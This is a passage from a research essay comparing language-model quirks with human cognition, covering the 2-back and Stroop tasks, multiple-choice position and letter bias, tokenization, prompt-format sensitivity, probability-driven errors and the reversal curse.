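In the 2-back task, participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a recent letter in the wrong position. People wrongly accept lures more often than ordinary non-matching letters. The models resembled people in this respect, but they also accepted 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people. This higher error rate on ordinary letters appeared in 39 of the 54 models. The models also barely distinguished true matches from lures, accepting true matches only 4.8 percentage points more often, compared with 36.7 points for people.

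The models did not have to remember anything, because the earlier letters stayed in the prompt. This makes their errors more surprising and suggests that the cause differs from that of human errors. A person must hold the letters in mind and keep updating them, while a model must find the right place in a text it already has. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared lure effect does not establish a shared mechanism.

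The models may also have misunderstood the task. Hou and colleagues cite Hu and Lewis (2025), who found that failures on this task can reflect misunderstanding rather than limited capacity. To address the same problem in animal research, Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, recommend giving each species a simple baseline task first. New Caledonian crows did badly on one search task, but did about as well as great apes after they had practised following human hands.

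Hou and colleagues used a similar check. They found that 32 models answered "match" at a reliably higher rate for true matches than for other letters, and the excess of false alarms in these models was about as large as before. But the check was easy to pass, and 19 of the 32 still had a balanced accuracy below 60%, where chance is 50%. Many of them may therefore have misunderstood the task. If so, their errors are poor evidence about any process that people use to do it, because the models were not doing the task.

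In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. "Red" in blue ink is harder than "red" in red ink. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label and told the models to ignore the word.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Answers that repeat the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |

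The effect has the same direction in both groups but a very different size. Some of the difference may come from the adaptation, because colour and word reach a person in different forms, while a model receives both as text. The difference is also smaller in larger models. In the nine largest, those with at least 27 billion weights, conflict raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points more than in people, which could be due to chance. The excess of false alarms on the 2-back task did not shrink in this way, averaging 35 points in the same nine models, although that estimate is very uncertain.

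Other tasks show the same mixture. Both groups did worse at repeating digits backwards than forwards. With nine digits forwards, the models scored 75.0% and people 32.7%, which is unsurprising when the digits remain in the prompt. With only three digits backwards, the models scored 61.1% and people 96.1%. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation of human scores from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer to it.

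Hou and colleagues did not test any people on the text versions, so differences between people and models may partly reflect differences between the two versions of each test. The text versions leave out timing and key presses, which help make some of the original tasks difficult. Each model gave only one answer at each step. The researchers tested no closed models, which include the strongest current assistants, and did not check whether the test materials were in the models' training data. They also chose the main measure for each task after seeing initial results. These limits cast more doubt on the exact sizes of the differences than on the 2-back result, since keeping the earlier letters visible should have made that task easier for the models.

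Two of the tasks concerned confidence, and in both the models' replies were misleading about the process behind them. One measure was the chance that a correct answer received higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. People scored 0.714 and the models 0.573. But when the researchers instead used the probabilities that the networks assigned to the two possible answers, which they could read properly for 41 models, the score was 0.763. The networks had information about which answers were likely to be correct, but their stated confidence mostly did not reflect it.

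In the other task, models judged whether strings of letters followed a grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each judgment. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, and 29 of these always bet low. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time and bet low every time, which in a person would look like extreme caution. The researchers then relabeled the bets A and B and switched which letter stood for the larger bet. Of the 51 models they retested, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for.

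## Do language models pick answers by position or label, and do people?

The models that kept betting on one letter in Hou and colleagues' experiment may have favored the letter itself, which is a label bias, or its place in the list, which is a position bias. The two are hard to tell apart because A almost always comes first, but the difference matters when comparing models with people. Survey researchers have known for decades that the order of a list influences people's answers, but a human preference for the letter A itself would be much odder.

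### How a model takes a multiple-choice test

In the usual format, the prompt contains a question, four options on separate lines marked A to D, and the word "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. Often a program reads the probabilities the model gives to the four letters and records the most probable one as the answer, without the model writing anything. If A has a probability of 0.40 and B has 0.38, the program records A, but a slight bias toward B would have changed the answer.

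Researchers can also have the model write out its answer, or compute the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that post-trained models' written answers are more robust than their first-token probabilities suggest. Some of the bias in early studies therefore probably came from the scoring method, and users reading the models' replies would have seen less of it.

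A test score alone does not reveal the bias. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers that got 84% of 50 multiple-choice questions right, but chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its developers could not tell whether it favoured the letter D or the last option. They asked each question three times with the answer texts in different positions and took the majority answer, which corrects for either bias without identifying which one is present. On a separate set of questions, this changed two answers, both for the better.

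### Rotating the options and changing the letters

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models with public weights on 12 multiple-choice tests, showing each question once for every rotation of its options. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was asked "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" The table shows two of the orders it saw, an invented order with the letters reversed, and the answer that each kind of pull would produce.

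| Options in the order shown | Chosen by content | Chosen for being first | Chosen for the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | heat | heat | heat |
| A electrical, B heat, C light, D solar | heat | electrical | electrical |
| D electrical, C heat, B light, A solar | heat | electrical | solar |

In the original order, content, position and label all lead to the correct answer. Rotating the options separates content from position and label, but separating position from label also requires reversing the letters. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so its answer changed from heat to electrical, solar and light. Ok and colleagues kept the letters in alphabetical order, so these answers do not show whether the model favored the letter A or the first position.

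The probabilities show that the model used the content of the options. In the three rotations where heat was not at A, heat had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. The other two options had probabilities near zero. Averaging over the rotations recovers the right answer, because heat's probabilities sum to 1.20 over these three orders and no other option's sum is more than 0.68. Heat was also the most probable option in the original order, so including that order cannot change the result.

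Rotation also makes it possible to measure two parts of the bias separately. Ok and colleagues say that a question flips if the model chooses a different text in different rotations. A question that does not flip puts exactly one answer on each letter, so only flips can make the letters uneven. It follows that

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers to questions that flip

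where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Suppose a model flips on 20% of questions and always answers A on those. It answers A in 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 40% of all cases. A model that flips on 80% of questions, answers A in 43.75% of those cases and spreads the rest evenly also answers A 40% of the time (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.4375). Both look equally biased, although one gives a consistent answer to four questions in five and the other to only one in five.

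Across the 41 models, less accurate models flipped more often (correlation −0.95). Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that changes its answer to a question must be wrong at least once, so high accuracy limits how often it can flip. But the correlation remained where that limit had no effect. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. The letters of the flipped answers mostly matched the models' general letter preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. An unsure model seems more likely to change its answer, and its letter preference then influences which answer it gives. Ok and colleagues do not claim to have shown that uncertainty causes the flips.

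### The letter or the place?

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed that a model follows position when it is unsure which of its top two or three options is right. They tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions and used the correct answers to find the orders that helped and hurt the models most. Accuracy differed by about 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orders, though a random shuffle would usually change a score much less. The models appeared unsure about the questions concerned. When asked whether more than one option could well be right, they answered yes for over 94% of them. One such question offered both "overpriced" and "expensive" as descriptions of goods in shops.

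Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attribute most of the bias to the option letters. They tested 20 models, including llama-30B, which scored 53.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Moving every correct answer to A raised its score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 preferred C and B.

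To separate the effect of letter from that of position, the researchers measured how much a model's success at finding the correct answer varied with the letter beside it. On MMLU, the standard deviation for GPT-3.5 was 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that B, for example, could stand beside any option in the list, it was still 5.1. That variation must come from the letters, because each letter now appeared in every position. When they removed the letters, the standard deviation between positions was only 1.0. Comparing 5.1 with 1.0 may exaggerate the role of the letters, because without them GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option, which changed the scoring as well as the prompt. Some other models, such as llama-30B, still had a pronounced position bias without letters.

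Zheng and colleagues' result did not settle the question. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) reversed the letters while leaving the options in place, and separately reversed the list while keeping each option with its letter. In 17 of 18 comparisons, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 changed more answers when the list was reversed than when the letters were. On a set of school science questions, Gemini Pro changed 5.7% of its answers when the letters moved and 15.7% when the options did. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid 400 legal questions from three models and showed them only the options, with the correct one in each slot in turn. If a model ignored the content, its accuracies for the four slots would add up to exactly 1, so any excess must come from the options' wording. As in the 2024 study, the remaining bias depended more on position than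 on the letters.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues measured whether models favor particular letters or positions, while Wei and colleagues counted how many answers change. If the preferred position varies from question to question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggested, reordering will change many answers, but the changes will mostly cancel out. The letters could then produce a smaller but more consistent bias.

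On survey questions, which have no correct answer, a lean toward one label can hide almost any other pattern in a model's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. All the models leaned toward A, even when the researchers randomised its position in the list. The lean was strongest in models with a few billion weights or fewer, and the researchers suggest that small models have not yet learned how to answer questions in this format. After averaging over all orders, they found that the pretrained models' answers were split almost equally among the options. This was true even when the question was whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

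### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Some of these numbers are several years old, but position can still change scores considerably. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, identified the answer positions Claude 3 Haiku tends to avoid and moved the correct answers there. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. They also found that accuracy was 67.1% without letters, 64.6% with the options in random order, and only 23.8% with both changes. They conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts, but it did well after either change alone, so a fault in how the program matched answers to options seems more likely.

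In the broadest recent test, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The figures below are in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Answering at once | After "Let's think step by step" |
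|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Larger models were generally less biased, though the largest Qwen3 model was worse than the 32-billion-parameter one when it answered without reasoning first. Reasoning step by step made most models steadier. Adding five worked examples without reasoning raised the smallest model's gap to 56.9 points, so the prompt can also introduce a bias. Even when it reasoned first, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, compared with 3.6 on English ones.

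Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as "nearly immune" to this bias. Their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4, already had almost no bias when it reasoned briefly. The researchers also kept A first and D last throughout, so the gaps they measured combine the effects of letter and position.

Other results from 2026 suggest that reasoning helps more when a question has a correct answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions after three examples in which the answer was always B. When B was wrong, the models chose it in only 1% to 2% of cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with about 8 or 9 billion weights on choices that depend on taste, such as attitude to risk. When the models explained their reasoning first,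 position bias became several times stronger in three of them. In the fourth, Qwen3, it reversed direction and also became stronger. Larger models may do better than these small ones. But reasoning can correct a bias only if it leads the model to a different option, and on a question of taste a model may find reasons for whichever option it was already inclined to pick.

### What people do with a list

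In survey research, a primacy effect is a tendency to choose options near the top of a list, and a recency effect is a tendency to choose those near the end. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American survey. The experiment asked about the qualities that parents value in a child and gave different respondents the same options in different orders. The theory predicted a primacy effect, strongest in people with low cognitive sophistication, and the data confirmed both predictions. The usual explanation, called satisficing, is that people consider the options in turn and settle for one that seems good enough.

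People tend to choose the top of a list that they read and the end of a list that someone reads to them, as Duffy describes in *Response Order Effects*. When they hear the list, they have less time to think about the early options and remember the last ones best. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that this distinction does not carry over directly to language models, which only receive text. They also cite Mackinnon and Wang, who argue that primacy effects in questionnaires matter little in practice.

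Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel's *Guess where* (2003) found that people writing a single multiple-choice question tend to put the correct answer in a middle position, and that people answering one tend to look for it there. Both groups preferred the middle to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. With four options, that ratio would put the answer at B or C about 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, the leading theory before this work was that people who guess choose at random.

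The effect is much weaker in the answer keys of real tests because test makers deliberately balance them. Researchers still disagree about how much position changes people's results on real tests. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* describes the research as inconclusive, partly because few studies have moved both the correct option and the wrong ones in large, real examinations.

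Language models that write test questions also place the answers unevenly, though not in the same way as people. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models usually put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models used D too rarely. They put the answer first even more often when the researchers removed the letters, so the letters reduced a position bias in this task. However, letters seem to have been the main source of bias when GPT-3.5 answered questions in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

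### How alike are the two?

Order affects the answers of both people and models, and the direction of the effect depends on the task. People read options from the top, but they tend to pick a middle option when they guess. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 also favored the middle, choosing B or C for 60% of the science questions when B or C was correct for 53% of them. The smallest Llama 2 model chose A 57% of the time and never chose D. Models seem to vary more than people do. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference even among models of different sizes from one family, which had learned from the same text. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models copy the position of correct answers in the tests they have read.

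The sizes of the human and model effects are hard to compare. The human ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 comes from isolated questions, where many people were presumably guessing, while most of the models' figures come from questions they could often answer. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions in the same rotations and look only at the ones each group finds hard. The newest models have small gaps on English questions, so the human effect could well be larger than theirs.

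Uncertainty seems to matter for both. Reordering the options changes models' answers most often when two options are close, and people tend to prefer the middle option when they have to guess. Small models have stronger biases, which roughly parallels Krosnick and Alwin's finding that order affects less cognitively sophisticated people more. But people who respond to order still have underlying opinions. Krosnick and Alwin found that reordering the options left the basic dimension of parental values in the answers essentially unchanged. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the order effects from their pretrained models' answers, the answers were split almost evenly among the options.

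The proposed causes also differ between people and models. According to the satisficing explanation, people favour early options because considering each one takes effort, so they settle for one that seems good enough. When a list is read aloud, they favour later options because those are easier to remember. A language model has the whole prompt available, so forgetting can't explain its order effects, as with the 2-back task, though it may still give some parts of the prompt more weight than others. On the scale of quirks, the order effect therefore belongs with behaviours that models and people share but that may have different causes. It is weak evidence against shared cognition, and also weak evidence for it, because many kinds of system could be sensitive to order.

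The letter bias seems to have no human counterpart. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues contrast it with human primacy, because the pull toward A remained when A was no longer first. The human evidence is limited, however, because the studies by Krosnick and Alwin and by Attali and Bar-Hillel concern positions in a list, and on an ordinary test the middle positions are also the letters B and C. A student who follows the advice to choose C when in doubt might be responding to either the position or the letter. An easy test with the letters in reverse order could separate the two. Until someone reports a large lean toward particular letters, it is reasonable to treat this bias as absent in people.

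Even so, the letter bias may reveal little about how a model thinks about a question. It acts where the network turns its judgment into a single token, a step people don't take when they tick a box. In Phi-3-mini's answers about the radiator, heat remained a strong candidate in every rotation, whether the bias toward A came from the letter or the position. The bias is a more serious problem for research that shows each question in only one order, as Kirchner showed by reversing the options in the Linda problem.

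## Do tokens, typos and formatting change answers in ways they do not for people?

The letter bias arises when a model gives its answer, but other quirks arise at the start, when software splits the question into tokens. Readers can look again at any letter on a page, but a model receives only a number for each token, and how a word is split depends on an algorithm that ran before training.

### How a tokenizer splits a word

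Modern language models use byte-pair encoding, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text. If the text contains only "berry" five times, "her" four times, "straw" three times and "dry" twice, the algorithm first merges "e" and "r", which are neighbours nine times.

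1. "e" followed by "r" occurs nine times, more than any other pair, so "er" becomes a token.
2. "r" followed by "y" occurs seven times, in "berry" and "dry", so "ry" becomes a token.
3. "b" followed by "er" and "er" followed by "ry" each occur five times. Whichever pair the program merges first, the next merge produces "berry".
4. Later merges produce "her" and then "straw".

If the program stops there, it will split "strawberry", which was not in the text, into "straw" and "berry". The network then receives two numbers, perhaps 311 and 87, and nothing about the number 87 indicates that "berry" contains two r's. Real vocabularies are far larger and differ between developers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok.

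Tokenization makes counting letters harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "straw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 2 = 3

A model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. It would have to learn those counts from the training text, for example from passages where people spell words out. Similarly, a person who hears a word has to remember its spelling to count its letters.

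### Letters, decimals and strange tokens

Most models of 2024 miscounted letters about half the time, according to The Argument, a magazine, and counting the r's in "strawberry" became the standard example. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 still answered two. On 28 April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could now answer correctly, but TechRadar (2026) reported that users were still getting wrong answers with "cranberry". In *How many r are in strawberry?*, a small online poll by Opper, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, all answered three. The strawberry error has therefore mostly gone, but the answer to that question is now all over the internet, and the failure on "cranberry" suggests that the general weakness remains.

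Larger tests support this. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Without reasoning first, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of single-token English words and 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Long words have more tokens, so length alone could explain some of the drop. To check this, the researchers also tested random strings of the same lengths as the words. Tokenizers break random letters into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English, which leaves the letters more visible. Across all six tasks, results for English and random strings differed reliably in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

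Other evidence suggests that tokens matter less. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. Larni and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. None of the models they tested scored above 6.75% at copying out the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, which a patient person could do by counting.

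People make a mild version of the letter-counting error. Alice Healy found in the 1970s that readers who were asked to mark every "t" in a passage often missed the one in "the", apparently because they read such a familiar word as a unit. But a reader who is told about the mistake can look again and find the letter.

A mistake with decimals is harder to classify. In 2024 several chatbots claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A tokenizer that splits numbers at the decimal point would put "11" where the other number has "9", and 11 is larger than 9. The training text could also explain the mistake, since section 9.11 of a document comes after section 9.9. Children who are learning decimals often make the same mistake, so it can happen without a tokenizer. A model that compares the numbers digit by digit should avoid it, so it is unlikely to be common in models that reason before answering.

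In early 2023 researchers found that the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username, made some of OpenAI's models produce replies that had nothing to do with the question. This can happen when a developer builds the tokenizer from one collection of text and trains the network on another. A username that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly appears in the second, training barely adjusts the weights for that token. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI has since dealt with many problems of this kind. People don't seem to have an equivalent problem, since a person who meets an unfamiliar name can usually still repeat it.

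### Typos in survey questions

In a 2024 study, Tjuatja and colleagues asked whether models react to changes in survey questions as people do. They gave nine models, including several versions of Llama 2, a total of 2,578 pairs of questions, each consisting of an original and an altered version. Some of the alterations should bring out one of five biases that survey researchers have found in people:

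- Acquiescence: people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says.
- Allow and forbid: people are readier to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.
- Response order: people favour options because of their place in the list.
- Odd and even scales: a middle option attracts answers that would otherwise go to one side or the other.
- Opinion floating: a "don't know" option takes some answers away from the middle option.

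The researchers also made changes that affected only the spelling. They replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, swapped letters within a word, or shuffled all of a word's letters except the first and last. None of these changes significantly affects people's answers. A model that responds to surveys as people do should therefore shift its answers in the human direction on the first group of alterations and keep them the same when only the spelling changes.

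No model matched people on all five biases, and all nine reacted to scrambled letters. The mismatch with people was worst in models whose post-training had used human ratings. The scrambling is an important control because a model that agrees more often when a question is leading seems to show acquiescence, but if swapping two letters moves its answers just as far, the better explanation is that almost any change will move them. The main weakness of the comparison is that the human results come from earlier research, in which people did not answer the same 2,578 question pairs.

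Scrambled words mainly slow people down. Rayner and colleagues found in 2006 that moving the first letters of words slowed readers more than moving letters in the middle. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) studied why such text stays readable and found that few English words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled. Pairs that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in such different contexts that it is easy to tell which is meant. BERT, an older language model, lost less accuracy on scrambled text than Sperduti expected.

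A scrambled word reaches a model as a different sequence of tokens. The small tokenizer above would keep "berry" as one token but split "brery" into "b", "r", "er" and "y". Models seem able to repair much of this damage. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given text one character at a time rebuild representations of whole words internally and work with those. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed heavily scrambled words. But a model that understands a scrambled question may still answer it differently, and Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models do.

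Later studies of survey answers had mixed results. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, changed questions from the World Values Survey in ten ways and, as their title indicates, found some human-like biases in nine models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that Tjuatja and colleagues had tested acquiescence by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say" to questions, because a "yes" or "no" to such a question can be ambiguous. Braun instead gave five newer models questions about legal texts in several wordings. The table shows how often three of them accepted the first of two possible answers when asked in English. In the "disagree" wording, the reply "no" counts as accepting it.

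| Wording | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| Is the first answer right? | 59% | 37% | 37% |
| Do you agree with the first answer? | 67% | 38% | 42% |
| Do you disagree with the first answer? | 41% | 8% | 43% |

Braun's counts fit a lean toward rejecting the first answer in every wording better than they fit his own conclusion, that the models were biased toward the word "no" whatever it meant. In the "disagree" wording, "no" means accepting the first answer, but he compared the number of "no" replies with the number of times the models had chosen the second answer in the neutral wording. If the models had been consistent, GPT-4o would have replied "no" 63% of the time, but it did so 43% of the time. Only the last row looks like acquiescence. Part of the lean may be a position bias, because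 the neutral wording mentioned the first answer first, which could have raised the figures in the top row.

On either explanation, the models mostly did not follow the human tendency to agree, which Braun puts at around 10%. People would then have the opposite bias rather than none. But no people answered these questions, and the German and Polish versions showed no clear pattern.

### Separators, spaces and capital letters

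Researchers often show a model a few worked examples before the real question, in a layout such as "Passage:" followed by a text and "Answer:" followed by a label. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order the same and changed only details such as the separator after "Passage", the spacing between parts and the capitalisation of the labels. For each task, they recorded the spread, which is a model's accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst.

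With ten randomly chosen layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, in LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples and after training on instructions. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so the layout could determine which model appeared better. In about 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, the other led by at least two points with a different layout.

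Small models are still sensitive to formatting. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) compared 30 punctuation marks and symbols as separators between examples, and found that the choice considerably affected the scores of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added spaces, tabs or line breaks to the end of programming problems. The success rate of one model with 7 billion weights ranged from 0% to 34.15%, depending on which characters came last. Tokenizers often combine a line break and the spaces after it into a single token, so a prompt that ends in a line break can give the model a sequence of tokens that was rare in training, even though the text looks the same to a programmer.

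The effect is much smaller in larger current assistants. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models lists of 10 to 160 instructions, either as plain text or in Markdown, which uses simple marks for headings and lists. For Claude Haiku and Sonnet 5, the format changed the share of instructions followed by at most about two percentage points. For Gemini Flash, the difference ranged from 1.7 points in favour of plain text to 5.1 in favour of Markdown, and neither format was consistently better. Only one of the Qwen models did fairly consistently better with one format, plain text, and its advantage reached 4.8 points with 160 instructions. Sclar and colleagues tested ten formats rather than two, so a comparable test would probably show a somewhat larger spread, but these differences are far below 76 points.

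Layout still has some effect on models' answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared several layouts of the same prompt across 28 combinations of model and task. The most successful layout, which used marks to separate the parts of the prompt, was best in only 12. The measured sensitivity hardly changed when the researchers considered only prompts with nearly equal numbers of tokens, so prompt length does not explain the differences.

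The format of the reply can matter too. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, told models to answer in formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. Models with public weights then did substantially worse in mathematics, science, logic and writing. Most of the loss came from the instruction itself, not from software that forces the reply into the right form. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the loss. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing.

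Presentation also affects people. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. Later, larger studies gave little support to the best-known claim about fonts, that a hard-to-read one makes people reason more carefully. People's sensitivity to presentation seems small, and it probably works through how easy the text is to read, which a space at the end of a prompt does not change.

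### Answers that are unlikely as text

Some language model errors depend on how likely the correct answer is as text and have little to do with how the question looks. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding a message requires no judgment about what it probably means. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. It also counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29 it still answered 30, a number that is much more common in text.

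McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way models are trained. A network that learns to predict text learns which sequences are common, and that knowledge will influence its answer even when it is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a model is decoding a cipher and the correct word is "owl". Because the model decodes letters imperfectly, the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by only 5 to 1, while ordinary text favours "own" by 100 to 1 after the words "a bridge of their". If the model combines the two, it favours the wrong word, "own", by 20 to 1. These numbers are invented, but McCoy and colleagues describe this kind of correction in models' answers.

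How common a task is also matters. Most shift ciphers on the internet move letters by 13 places, and GPT-4 did much better with that shift than with 12. Asked to decode one sentence shifted by 12, it replied, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was about something not having been planned from the beginning.

A year later, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length. It did much better overall than the earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher was still only 47% for the least likely answers, compared with 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely answers. The disadvantage on rare versions of a task had mostly gone, and reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. Models have improved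 a great deal since o1, so the differences in accuracy may be smaller now. Even if a model gets every answer right, the effect could still show up in the number of tokens it uses.

People sometimes do this too. McCoy and colleagues cite work in which people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. The researchers expect that people decoding the cipher would sometimes write "own" for "owl", but would be better than language models at ignoring probability when a task requires it. They did not test any people, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one.

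### An illusion or a difference in thought?

McCoy and colleagues compare some quirks of models to the blind spot in human vision. The optic nerve leaves the eye at a point with no light-sensitive cells, so everyone has a small region where they see nothing. This gap comes from the structure of the eye and doesn't show that people reason badly about whatever falls there. Similarly, in one illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person will now give the right answer about their length.

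Letter counting fits this comparison fairly well. The tokenizer hides the letters, and the model makes fewer errors when it reasons first, much as a ruler helps with the lines. The effect of trailing spaces in a prompt also seems to fit, since the same model can solve the problem when the prompt ends differently. If both effects come only from the encoding, they are not evidence for or against shared cognition.

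The comparison works less well for the survey questions. A person who stumbles over a misspelled question about immigration still has the same opinion. If a model's answer changes even though it can recover the question's meaning, the encoding may have started the change, but something else must explain why the answer changed so easily. The model may have had no settled opinion, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results for pretrained models also suggest.

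The effect of probable answers depends on what the model is about to write, not on the encoding, and it persisted in a model trained to reason. It also resembles belief bias, which people show strongly, so the cipher errors probably differ from human behaviour in degree, while letter counting looks more alien. Yet the cipher errors are better evidence about how models arrive at their answers, because no one can attribute them to the tokenizer.

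## Why do models that learn "A is B" fail on "B is A", and do people fail too?

Training to predict the next token probably causes the cipher errors, and it also limits how a model can use the facts it learns. Someone who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. A language model trained on the fact only in that order often can't. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and tested it in several ways.

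### Invented composers and real mothers

The researchers had GPT-4 make up facts about people who do not exist, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, so that no model could have learned them already. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts, and always after it in another 30. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked about each fact in both directions, using wordings that were not in the training set. The table gives the share of questions that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, answered correctly.

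| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% figure is low partly because the model had to reproduce a description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. The model got almost nothing right in the reverse direction. The training set also contained 30 other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help. Using more training sentences, other sizes of GPT-3 or a Llama model did not help either.

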